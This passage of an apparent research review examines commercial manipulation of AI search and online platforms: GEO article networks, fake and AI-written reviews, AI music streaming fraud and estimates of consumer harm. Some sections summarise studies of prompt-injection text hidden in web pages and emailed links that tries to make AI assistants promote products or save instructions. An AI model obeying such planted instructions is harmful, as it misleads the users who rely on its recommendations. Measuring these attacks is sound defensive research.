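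Microsoft counted attempts, so the figure doesn't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any later recommendation changed. It could also greatly understate exposure, because a company can put one text behind a button on every page of its site. The researchers counted only links in emails and would have missed buttons on pages that nobody emailed. They call the technique widespread but don't say how many links they examined. Free tools for making such buttons already exist, so further growth is likely.

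In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for nearly 4,000 known prompt-injection phrasings, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They added results from two services that scan internet servers, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news stories about prompt injection. This left 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages.

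Most of the instructions weren't commercial. Site owners often wanted to confuse automated visitors, protect their text or catch bots filling in forms. The researchers classed 1,521 instructions, on 139 sites, as attempts to manipulate reputation, and 1,040 of those promoted a product or other content. One site accounted for 541 of the 1,521. The practice was rare, at about one page in a million, but it may have grown since. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026.

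They also tested whether the instructions worked by having 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). Small models reading plain text followed them 8% of the time, while commercial models such as GPT did so in 5 of 800 trials. The test covered instructions of all kinds, so it doesn't show how well the promotional ones work. It also used known phrasings, which developers can train their models to resist. The count would have missed any company that wrote new instructions or showed them only to AI agents, and such a company might have had more success.

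### Pages that AI wrote

The contest model predicts that AI search will be easier to fill with promotion when text costs less to produce. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how much AI-written text AI search services already cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four services and ran the cited pages through Pangram, which detects AI writing. About 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read appeared to be AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

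Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by AI, but it classified as human-written 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written content. If all 105 were AI-written and the same error rate applied to the cited pages, the true share of AI-written pages among them would be about 23% instead of 16%. Some of the 105 articles may have been written by people, in which case this correction is too large.

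The audit is weak evidence about commercial manipulation, because AI-written pages may be accurate and have nothing to sell, and agencies can pay people to write misleading articles. Its questions also weren't about shopping, though some of the health questions concerned supplements. The audit does show that AI systems regularly retrieve AI-written pages, so using AI to cut writing costs doesn't necessarily keep sellers' pages out of AI answers.

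### Comparing the counts

| Study | What it counts | Honest or non-commercial material it may include | Manipulation it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bevendorff and colleagues | Search results with affiliate links | Honest reviews that earn commissions | Paid articles without affiliate links |
| Tang and colleagues | Promotional articles from accounts that seem to coordinate | Unpaid articles by ordinary bloggers | Other platforms, and accounts that the name searches didn't reach |
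| Minuttia and Convex Works | Cited listicles that promote their own publisher | Accurate lists with a clear disclosure | Praise on other companies' sites |
| Microsoft | Distinct memory instructions in emailed links | Little, since all of them promoted a company | Links that nobody emailed |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Known instruction phrases in web pages | Instructions that protect a site's text or catch bots | Ordinary false claims, new phrasings and most other languages |
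| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Cited pages that a detector classes as AI-written | Useful pages written with AI | Promotion written by people |

The studies use units too different to add up or rank. Fifty button texts could reach more people than 1,000 articles that no AI service ever retrieves. The table also has a large gap, because none of these studies would count a paid article that a person wrote and that has no affiliate links, such as favourable coverage that the maker of a blood-pressure monitor bought in a respected magazine. AI services give established outlets more weight, so such articles may be among the most effective kinds of promotion and the hardest to measure.

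### How large is the GEO trade?

Nobody seems to have measured total spending on GEO, but prices give a rough idea of the low end. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026; roughly, "from 9.9-yuan poisoning to thousand-yuan guarantees, can anyone be AI's top pick?") reports packages from 9.9 yuan, less than $2, to several thousand yuan. The Fudan team paid $14 for 13 posts. At that rate, all 466,357 placements in Tang's network would have cost about $500,000. Ordinary clients probably pay more, but the estimate shows that placing articles on this scale doesn't require an enormous budget.

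Investors have put much more into companies that track how AI services describe a brand. Profound raised $55 million in 2025, Evertune raised $19 million over 2024 and 2025, and Azoma raised $4 million. These companies sell measurement and advice as well as help with visibility, so their funding doesn't measure manipulation. It does suggest investors expect businesses to keep paying for a place in AI answers.

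Growing traffic from chatbots explains the spending on generative engine optimization (GEO). By September 2025, chatbots were sending people to other websites more than 230 million times a month, three times as often as a year earlier, according to Similarweb figures quoted by PPC Land. Ahrefs found that AI search produced only 0.5% of its visits but 12.1% of its sign-ups. Other businesses may not get the same results, but if they did, a fair amount of spending on GEO would be justified.

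Clients often can't tell what they are paying for. 古廿 describes a moving company that paid several thousand yuan for a promised high ranking, opened several accounts and posted articles for nearly a month. It got no visibility and had trouble getting a refund. A logistics company founded in 2024 found that its vendor had published articles celebrating the company's tenth anniversary. Vendors typically offer screenshots of AI answers as proof, but answers change so much between runs that a screenshot may only show a lucky result.

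GEO vendors also use these methods to find their own customers. Since 2025, accounts in Tang's network have published 2,628 placements whose titles advertise GEO services. When the team asked AI services which GEO vendors were good, 21 of 25 answers named at least one vendor that the network promotes.

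## Platform data on fake reviews and mass-produced content

Researchers can seldom see the payments behind paid articles, but they have come much closer to seeing those behind fake Amazon reviews. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, describes large private groups on Facebook and other sites where sellers look for reviewers. A reviewer buys the product on Amazon and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price. Because the reviewer bought the product through Amazon, the review can carry the site's "Verified Purchase" badge.

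UCLA undergraduates joined these groups and recorded which products sellers were promoting, according to the team's account on the website of the American Association for Physician Leadership. The team also collected the products' ratings, reviews, sales ranks, prices and advertising from Amazon. It knew when each seller started and stopped asking for reviews, so it could compare each product before, during and after that period.

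The full study, *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), found that average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. Sales rose too. A seller may advertise more or cut its price in the same weeks, so a before-and-after comparison can't show that the reviews raised sales. But Amazon briefly changed its policy and deleted far more reviews than usual. The team compared sellers affected by this change with others and showed that the fake reviews had a large effect on sales.

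When sellers stopped buying reviews, their average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that many of the products were poor and that buyers were finding out. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. If the maker of a blood-pressure monitor refunded 20 reviewers $40 each, and the better rating brought in three extra sales a day at a profit of $10 each, the maker would recover the $800 in 27 days. It would then earn extra profit for over two months before a typical deletion.

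The team estimated that up to 4.5 million sellers had used such groups within a year. It extrapolated that figure from the groups it watched, so the estimate is much less certain than the sales results.

Bought reviews can also influence AI-generated summaries on shopping sites. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* found that sellers who manipulate reviews get more positive summaries than other sellers with similar ratings. Their sales ranks improved more than their competitors' after the summaries appeared. This fits Frankel and Kartik's prediction that people have more reason to fake a signal when more observers rely on it.

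### Which businesses cheat

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas used the restaurant reviews that Yelp's filter hides as a proxy for fraud. The filter hid roughly 16% of restaurant reviews. Boston University, where Zervas taught, reported that at least 16% of reviews were fake. The true share could be higher or lower, because a filter can miss convincing fakes and hide honest reviews.

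The comparisons between restaurants are more useful, provided the filter makes similar mistakes for all of them. Restaurants with few reviews, or with recent bad ones, were more likely to have suspicious praise. Chains, which gain less from Yelp because diners already know them, cheated least. Restaurants with more local competition received more negative reviews that looked suspicious. Luca and Zervas also looked at businesses that a Yelp sting had caught trying to buy reviews, and found a similar pattern. An owner who merely encourages customers to post reviews and tells them how is in a grey area, according to Alabama Public Radio (2013).

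Berman and Katona's and Frankel and Kartik's models left open whether the best sellers also try hardest to be visible. These studies offer some evidence that, for fake reviews, they mostly don't. However, He and colleagues found that some sellers bought fake reviews for products that already had many reviews and high ratings. A well-rated product on Amazon still competes for the top of the page, whereas a well-known restaurant chain doesn't depend on its place on Yelp.

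### How many reviews AI writes

AI can write the text of a fake review at almost no cost, and readers can't recognise it. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could tell real product reviews from AI-written ones. Participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially bad at spotting fake negative ones. General-purpose language models did no better, because they tended to label most reviews as real.

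Software built for the task does much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on reviews written before 2020 and on AI-written counterparts from four models. The results for 200 Amazon reviews were:

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed, depending on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
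| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 31% | 26–51% |

These figures are close to best-case because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off score using the same texts they tested it on. Detectors often do worse on unfamiliar material. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained a detector on AI-written reviews of businesses. It scored 99.98% on similar reviews, on a measure that combines missed AI text and false alarms, but did worse on Reddit posts, film reviews and news.

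The clearest count of AI-written reviews comes from Pangram, using its own detector. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran the detector on 30,000 reviews from the front pages of 500 best-selling products, and it flagged 909 (3%). Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars and 10% gave one star, compared with 59% and 22% of the human reviews.

A low count like this depends heavily on the detector. If $f$ is the share of human reviews that it wrongly flags and $m$ the share of AI reviews that it misses, then the true share of AI reviews is

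$$p = \frac{\text{share flagged} - f}{1 - f - m}.$$

With Pangram's error rates from the table, if 3% of reviews are flagged, the true AI-written share is about 2.5%. If GPTZero had flagged 3%, the true share would be about 0.7%, because about four in five flags would be mistakes. Pangram's 0.5% false-positive rate is based on about one mistake in 200 reviews, so the real rate could be 1% or 2%. But Spero counted only high-confidence cases, which should produce fewer false flags than the very low cut-off in Jabarian and Imas's test. An estimate of 2–3% seems reasonable for best-sellers in mid-2025. It is weak evidence about obscure products or reviews written with the models now on sale.

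### An AI-written review can be honest

An AI-text detector would probably flag a review that a chatbot wrote from a customer's notes, even if the customer had used the product and nobody had paid for the review. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that Amazon and Trustpilot allow this kind of help, while Yelp wants reviewers to use their own words.

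AI detectors can flag human writing that AI has only lightly edited. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged 64–80% of such academic abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. When the researchers ran fully AI-written abstracts through tools that disguise AI text, the detectors caught fewer than 4%. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to one such tool a year earlier, so the tools may have improved. If detectors handle reviews as they handle abstracts, a count based on them includes some honest customers' reviews and misses the most carefully disguised fakes.

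Spero found the "Verified Purchase" badge on 93% of the flagged reviews and concluded that shoppers can no longer rely on it. But the badge would also appear on reviews by honest customers who used a chatbot and by the refunded reviewers from the Facebook groups, so neither the badge nor the detector shows whether a seller paid for a review.

### What happens to reviews when AI improves

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, avoid detectors altogether. They took 13.8 million reviews of businesses on Trustpilot from 2023 and 2024, and ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price. If people use AI to write fake reviews, the reviews should change just after those dates. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it can connect it to a real transaction, so any change should be larger among unverified reviews. The researchers measured

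$$\text{effect} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}),$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the average results for unverified and verified reviews of the same company, in the seven days before and after each date. Subtracting the second term removes anything that affected both kinds, such as a holiday.

Unverified ratings fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ratings. The share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points, or roughly one review in 300, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models caused most of the change, and price cuts had little effect. The change was largest for the companies with the most reviews and those with the fewest. New models also led to short bursts of reviews.

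Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms are using AI to attack their rivals, which would match the attacks that Luca and Zervas found among competing restaurants. But unverified reviews were already about one star lower than verified ones, which means that many of their writers were unhappy customers. A better chatbot could instead have helped more of them complain. One might expect reviews to become more alike if a few firms were producing them in bulk, but there was no detectable increase in similarity. Two of the ten dates involved models for live conversation, which seem unlikely to matter much to people who write fake reviews.

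The direction of the effect differs from Spero's result, in which AI-written reviews were mostly positive. Both could be right. Lerman and colleagues measure a change around certain dates, and they see only the reviews that Trustpilot left online. If Trustpilot's filters catch fake praise more easily than fake complaints, the remaining fakes will be more negative overall than those submitted. The study also can't estimate how many reviews AI writes in total, since reviews from people already using AI before a release count as part of the baseline.

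### How fake streams take money from artists

A fake review earns nothing until somebody reads it and buys the product. On a music service, a song can earn money without a single human listener. Most services put a share of their revenue into a pool each month and divide it in proportion to streams. If the pool is $P$, real listeners play $N$ songs and bots play $F$, an artist with $n$ streams receives

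$$P\,\frac{n}{N+F}.$$

Suppose the pool is $1 million and there are 200 million real streams, and a fraudster adds 10 million fake ones:

| | No fraud | Undetected fraud | Service removes 85% of the fake streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams that share the pool | 200 million | 210 million | 201.5 million |
| Payment per stream | 0.500 cents | 0.476 cents | 0.496 cents |
| Artist with 1 million real streams | $5,000 | $4,762 | $4,963 |
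| Fraudster | $0 | $47,619 | $7,444 |

Every artist loses the same proportion of their royalties, 4.8% if nobody detects the fraud. These losses add up to the fraudster's gain, so Tullock's accounting treats them as a transfer and counts as losses only the computing and labour that go into the scheme and the cost of policing it. The example leaves out the subscription fees that bot accounts may pay, part of which would go back into the pool.

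An AI song that people choose to hear also reduces the payment per stream, as any popular song does. This is ordinary competition, even if other musicians dislike it.

### Half the uploads, a few per cent of the listening

The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed data on AI music. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. These tracks received only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent.

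Deezer received about 10,000 AI tracks a day in early 2025 (The Star, *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, 2026) and nearly 30,000 by that August (Michigan Public, 2025). The daily figure reached 60,000 in January 2026, or 39% of deliveries (Music Business Worldwide), and almost 75,000 in April, or 44% (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026). These last two shares imply that other music stayed level at about 95,000 tracks a day, so AI tracks were adding to the total without visibly replacing human uploads. If other uploads have stayed at that level since, AI tracks still make up just under half of the total on an average day.

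AI tracks account for 1–3% of all streams, but if 85% of those are fake, people choosing to play AI tracks account for only 0.15–0.45%. This is an imperfect measure of demand because Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. The Star reports that AI bands on Spotify, which did not tell listeners how the music was made, were drawing millions of streams.

Keeping AI tracks out of recommendations also raises the share of their streams that are fake, by reducing real listening. Of every 100 AI streams, 85 may be fake and 15 real. If recommendations tripled the real streams to 45, the fake share would fall to about 65% with the same amount of fraud.

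Deezer also says the main purpose of uploading AI tracks is evidently fraud. But the 85% is a share of streams, and a few tracks could account for most of them. Many other tracks may have been uploaded by people who were experimenting or hoping for a hit, and may have no streams at all. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public that much of the AI music was essentially spam, which is more plausible than nearly all of it being part of a fraud.

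Most streaming fraud on Deezer doesn't seem to involve AI music. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that 8% of all streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If AI tracks had 1–3% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, fraudulent AI streams made up 0.85 to 2.55 of those 8 percentage points, and at least two-thirds of fraudulent streams went to other music.

### The Michael Smith case

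AI tracks are useful to fraudsters because a billion plays of one song would attract attention, but a few thousand plays each of many songs may not. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used bots to stream hundreds of thousands of AI songs billions of times, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he ran up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. They produced 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

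According to the charging documents, Smith calculated in 2017 that 1,040 accounts playing about 636 songs each would produce 661,440 streams a day. At half a cent per stream, that would bring in $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each account would earn about $95 a month, far more than an ordinary subscription costs.

Smith pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud on March 19, 2026, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison on October 6, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had asked for nearly four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Smith also agreed to return the $8 million the scheme earned between 2017 and 2024. Cooke calls this the first US conviction of a streaming fraudster, though Denmark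 had already prosecuted one.

Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had hardly affected any artist, which prosecutors and industry groups disputed. The arithmetic partly supports both sides. If the services' pools came to $50 billion over those years (an assumed figure), an artist who earned $10,000 from them lost about $1.60. No single artist would have noticed the loss or had reason to sue. But the losses added up to $8 million, and many such schemes running at once would cost artists a noticeable share of their income.

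### Uploads, attention and income

Smith's songs earned millions with almost no human audience, while most of the AI tracks on Deezer seem to earn very little. Counting uploads alone would miss this difference, as it would for the other kinds of bulk content:

| Content | Amount published | Attention | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tracks on Deezer | Nearly 90,000 a day | 1–3% of streams, many of them by bots | None from streams that Deezer identifies as fraudulent |
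| Michael Smith's songs | Hundreds of thousands | Billions of streams by bots | About $8 million |
| GEO articles in Tang and colleagues' network | About 466,000 placements | A median of 9 followers per account on Bilibili, but 4.5% of the pages AI services cited in a targeted test | Fees from clients, total unknown |
| Flagged Amazon reviews in Spero's sample | 909 | Front pages of best-selling products | Unknown |

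The reviews are by far the smallest group, but shoppers see them just before deciding what to buy, so one fake review may do more damage than thousands of songs that nobody plays.

### AI-written books and web pages

Counts of AI-written books are less reliable than Deezer's counts of AI-generated songs. In 2023 Amazon began asking people who publish through its Kindle service to declare AI-generated text, but not text they wrote themselves and only edited with AI. Amazon did not show these declarations to buyers, so outsiders have to run a detector on a sample of books or estimate from the number of new titles, which also includes books written by people.

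The detectors themselves may be good enough for the task. Jabarian and Imas's test included 1,000 excerpts from novels published before 2000, along with AI versions, and Pangram classified all of them correctly. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.45% of the human excerpts, and RoBERTa flagged more than half. These long passages give a detector more evidence than a short review does. In a test by the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, some detectors correctly identified all the human writing and others failed on every text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. That test used only human writing, so it doesn't show how many AI-written books a detector would miss.

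How much mass-produced books cost other authors depends on how each book earns money. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, divides a monthly fund by pages read, much as music services divide theirs by streams. A book that nobody opens takes nothing from this fund, unless bots turn its pages. In an ordinary sale, the buyer pays before reading, so a worthless guide to blood-pressure monitors can earn its price from each person who mistakes it for a good one. A publisher with hundreds of such guides needs only a few sales of each to make money.

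Researchers can more easily estimate how many web pages are AI-generated than how many are mass-produced. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) examined 186,000 articles from the websites of about 1,500 newspapers and classed roughly 9% as partly or fully AI-generated. The researchers used the AI detector Pangram and checked a balanced sample of 1,000 articles with another detector, GPTZero. The two agreed on 490 of the 500 articles Pangram had classed as human, but on only 392 of the 500 it had classed as AI-generated.

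A detector gives the same label to a local paper that uses AI for its weather report and a publisher that uses AI to write hundreds of nearly identical product comparisons. Only the publisher is flooding the web, even if the paper ought to disclose its use of AI. To distinguish the two, researchers have to look at how many pages a publisher produces, how much they repeat one another and how they earn money. Bevendorff and colleagues did this by hand to identify the review farms in Google's results. This takes far more work than running a detector, which helps explain why there are more estimates of AI-written text than of mass-produced pages.

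### The platforms' interest in their own figures

Deezer has sold its detector to other companies since January 2026, and Billboard uses it to check its music charts. Deezer therefore benefits if the industry sees AI music as a large problem that Deezer has under control. Its figures support both views, since it reports that half of uploads come from AI and that the effect on artists' royalties is minimal. The figures may still be accurate, and no other service seems to publish as much data.

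Deezer says its tool misses about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human track in 10,000, which would be fewer than ten a day out of about 95,000 human tracks. But Michigan Public reports that the tool can only recognise songs from certain generators and that people can get around it, so the number of AI uploads could be higher than Deezer's count. The tool also looks for fully generated songs, so the figures largely leave out musicians who use AI for part of their work.

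Some of Deezer's published figures are hard to reconcile. It tagged 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and had detected more than 42 million by August 2026. That leaves over 28 million for the first eight months of 2026, or almost 118,000 a day, but reported uploads for that period were between 60,000 and 90,000 a day. Deezer may have scanned music already in its catalogue, but its announcements don't explain the gap.

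Review sites depend on people trusting their reviews, so they have an incentive to report removing enough fakes to seem vigilant, but not so many, say 40% of all reviews, that users worry. Trustpilot reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake, most of them through automated detection. It could be catching nearly every fake or missing most of them, and only an independent check of the reviews it leaves online could show which.

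## Estimates of the cost to buyers and honest sellers

To estimate the losses caused by fake reviews or AI-written books, researchers have to work out what people would have bought otherwise and put a value on the difference. Counting the reviews and books doesn't measure this. Economists have estimated the losses from fake reviews with a shopping experiment and with a model of Amazon. The two estimates of loss per dollar spent differ by a factor of more than ten.

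### A shopping experiment with real prizes

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) asked 10,000 UK adults to shop on an imitation of Amazon. Each person picked a category (headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners) and then chose one of five products at the same price. The study's funder, the consumer group Which?, had rated one of the five a "Best Buy", one a "Don't Buy" and the other three in between, but shoppers didn't see these ratings. Some shoppers won the product they chose, which gave all of them a reason to choose carefully.

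The researchers randomly assigned shoppers to six versions of the shop. In the first, all the reviews were informative. In the other five, the worst product's rating was inflated by about 1.4 stars to 4.8, which also moved the product up the page.

| What shoppers saw | Chose the worst product | Chose the best product | Average value lost per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fake reviews | 10.5% | 28.3% | – |
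| Inflated stars | 16.3% | 26.7% | £2.78 |
| Inflated stars and plausible fake text | 23.1% | 23.1% | £7.16 |
| Inflated stars and clumsy fake text | 21.5% | 24.0% | £6.18 |
| Stars, plausible text and a platform endorsement | 24.8% | 24.7% | £7.17 |
| The same, with a warning about fake reviews | 18.9% | 23.9% | £4.15 |

Star ratings and plausible text together more than doubled the worst product's share. Clumsy text worked nearly as well, even though it included reviews of a face cream and reviews whose writers admitted that the seller had offered them money.

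The values come from a separate survey of 1,000 people who saw the products' features and the Which? test scores. Each person stated the most they would pay for each product, and the researchers then drew a random price. Lottery winners bought the product at that price if they had stated a higher figure, and kept the money if they had stated a lower one. This rule encourages honest answers, because people who overstate risk paying more than the product is worth to them, and people who understate risk missing a good purchase. On average, people valued the best headphones at £25.78 and the worst at £6.49.

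Akesson and colleagues report the £7.16 loss as 12 cents per dollar spent, but that figure is £7.16 divided by £58.85, the average value of the products that the first group chose, rather than by their listed prices. The published averages imply that shoppers chose products priced at roughly £75 to £85, so the loss was about 8 to 10 pence per pound spent. Sampling error alone means the average loss could be anywhere from about £4 to £10.

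Even the lower figure may be too high, because the people who valued the products had seen the "Don't Buy" verdict, and reading that experts advise against a mediocre dash-cam may be more disappointing than owning one. The setting also made losses likely, since every shopper outside the first group was shown a bad product with inflated ratings, and everyone had to choose a product. The estimate therefore applies to a market where bad products already have inflated ratings, and can't be multiplied by all online spending.

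The warning was a banner that said some reviews were fake and gave tips for spotting them. It recovered about £3 of the £7 loss, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to £6. Most shoppers who avoided the worst product because of the banner chose a middling one instead. People who said they distrusted Amazon reviews lost 8 cents per dollar, compared with 13 cents for those who trusted them. Frequent Amazon users were misled by fake reviews more often than occasional users, perhaps because they spent less time choosing and relied more on star ratings.

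### A model of Amazon's marketplace

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) presents a model of Amazon in which sellers can change their prices and shoppers can leave without buying, as they can in a real market. The model distinguishes the harm of believing fake reviews (misinformation) from the harm of doubting honest ones (mistrust).

Suppose an honest product's rating $R$, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals its true quality $q$. A shopper who knows that some sellers cheat, but not which ones, expects a quality of

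$$E[q \mid R] = P(F \mid R)\,E[q \mid R, F] + \big(1 - P(F \mid R)\big)R ,$$

where $F$ means that the seller has bought reviews. Take two blood-pressure monitors, both rated 0.9. The shopper thinks that 40% of monitors with this rating have fake reviews and that the true quality of those is 0.5. The expected quality is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.74, for both monitors. The honest seller's monitor looks worse than it is, and the cheat's looks better. But a fully trusting shopper would have valued the cheat's monitor at 0.9, so mistrust also offers some protection.

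To apply this to Amazon, the researchers used about 1,500 products whose sellers had recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. They estimated that on average 47% of these products' reviews were fake, and that the fakes had raised ratings by 0.7 stars. After removing the fakes, they estimated that a customer had a five-star experience with these products 41% of the time, compared with 64% for honest competitors.

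They also paid 401 people to guess how likely various products were to have fake reviews. The average guess was 42% for products that did and 39% for products that didn't. A second group, who could also read the reviews, did no better, averaging 35.2% and 34.8%. But the payment rule gave people a reason to misreport their beliefs. A person who answered $x$% received $x$ cents if the product had fake reviews and $100-x$ cents if it didn't, so someone who believed the chance was 40% could expect 52 cents from answering honestly and 60 cents from answering zero. Most people seem not to have noticed this, but the reported beliefs determine the model's level of mistrust.

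Finally, the researchers simulated the market with and without fake reviews, and with and without mistrust. With neither, total sales were about $188 million. The table shows the changes from that baseline after sellers adjust their prices.

| | Misinformation only | Mistrust only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' welfare | −$1.26 million | +$0.24 million | −$1.08 million |
| Honest sellers' profits | −$2.76 million | −$1.51 million | −$4.27 million |
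| Cheating sellers' profits | +$4.08 million | −$0.48 million | +$3.74 million |
| Amazon's revenue | +$0.13 million | −$0.33 million | −$0.18 million |

Mistrust on its own slightly helps buyers. When people can't rely on ratings to tell good products from bad ones, a good seller can't charge much more than a bad one, so prices fall. With prices held fixed, mistrust would have cost buyers $0.07 million.

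Honest sellers lose about four times as much as buyers. They sell 4% fewer items at slightly lower prices, while cheats sell 25% more and raise their prices. But most of what honest sellers lose goes to the cheats. Across buyers and all sellers, the net loss is $1.6 million, not counting the cost of buying and policing reviews.

A fake review costs the seller less than the refund, because the seller gets most of the price back through Amazon. Gandhi and colleagues put the net cost at the product's production cost plus about a quarter of its price. For a $40 monitor that costs $15 to make, that is about $25. Most of the cheating sellers in the data would recover the cost of a review within a few quarters. Only about half of the honest sellers would recover it within two years, since their ratings were already better and were based on more reviews.

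The draft's text and table disagree in places. The text gives the average harm to a buyer as both $0.24 and $0.15, while the table's totals imply about $0.21 per item sold. According to the text, Amazon gains slightly from fake reviews, but the table shows a loss of about 1%. An updated version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li's *Misinformation and Mistrust* (2025), concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform. It still attributes most of the buyers' loss to misinformation. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, which describes the 2025 version, honest sellers suffer more from mistrust than from misinformation. The 2024 table shows the reverse, so this result seems sensitive to details of the model.

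The model keeps the same products on sale throughout. If honest sellers lose 5% of their profits year after year, some may leave or stop improving their products, and a good newcomer may never get started. But fake reviews could also help a good newcomer get noticed. Either effect could be larger than the small gain buyers get from lower prices.

### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Buyers in the Amazon model lose about 0.6 cents per dollar spent, compared with 8 to 10 cents in the experiment. Two differences explain most of this gap.

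Fake reviews led an extra 12.6% of shoppers to choose the worst product in the experiment. They changed a smaller share of purchases in the model of Amazon, where they increased cheating sellers' sales by 168,000 items, or 3.3% of everything sold. Most products on Amazon come from honest sellers, and a real shopper may never see a cheating seller's listing.

Each mistake also cost less on Amazon than in the experiment. Dividing the total loss by the number of extra purchases gives about £57 in the experiment, or roughly 70% of the price, and $6.40 on Amazon, less than a fifth of the average price.

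The model probably misses some serious mistakes, because it measures quality by how often customers give five stars. An owner can be happy with an inaccurate blood-pressure monitor for years. Which? tests products in ways that customers can't, so the experiment can detect such defects. The model's figure is more believable for a typical cheap item on Amazon. For products whose faults are expensive or dangerous and hard to notice, the loss per mistaken purchase could be much closer to the experiment's.

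### The UK government's estimate

The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Investigating the prevalence and impact of fake reviews* estimates the harm to UK consumers at £50 million to £312 million a year. For the research, described in the department's *Fake online reviews research*, the consultancy Alma Economics trained a machine-learning model to predict which reviews on popular shopping sites were fake and ran an online experiment to measure how fake reviews change what people choose.

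The model classed 11% to 15% of reviews as fake in the three types of product it covered (consumer electronics, home and kitchen goods, and sports and outdoor equipment). KPMG's *Fake reviews and drip pricing* (2023) summarises these results. In the experiment, well-written fake reviews made people 3.1% more likely to buy a product, and 9.2% more likely if it cost over £80.

The top of the range is six times the bottom. Even the top figure excludes services, effects on consumers' later behaviour and the separate effect of inflated star ratings, according to Alma Economics' *The impact of online fake reviews* (2023). Star ratings alone caused almost two-fifths of the loss in Akesson's experiment, so leaving them out could matter. The estimate also depends on which reviews a classifier labelled as fake.

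By a rough calculation, the UK government's estimate is much closer to the Amazon model than to the experiment. At the experiment's loss of 12 pence per pound, losses would reach £312 million, the top of the government's range, on only £2.6 billion of purchases, far less than people in the UK spend online each year. At the Amazon model's 0.6 pence, the range corresponds to purchases of between £8 billion and £52 billion.

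In Alma's test, poorly written fake reviews made people 5.3% less likely to buy. Similar text had little negative effect in Akesson's experiment, probably because it came with a 4.8-star rating and because fewer people in that group said they had read the reviews. Alma's result suggests that the harm from fake reviews may have grown since 2023, because a seller can use a language model to turn a clumsy fake that puts buyers off into a fluent one that attracts them, at almost no cost.

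Alma also showed some shoppers a notice that the platform had taken steps to moderate misleading content, but the notice made no difference to what they bought. Akesson's banner may have worked better because it said that fakes were still present and explained what to look for. A warning that works may also make people doubt honest reviews. In the theoretical model in Knapp's *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, raising awareness has opposing effects on naive consumers and on those who already know about fakes.

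### Three times as many books, and a small gain for readers

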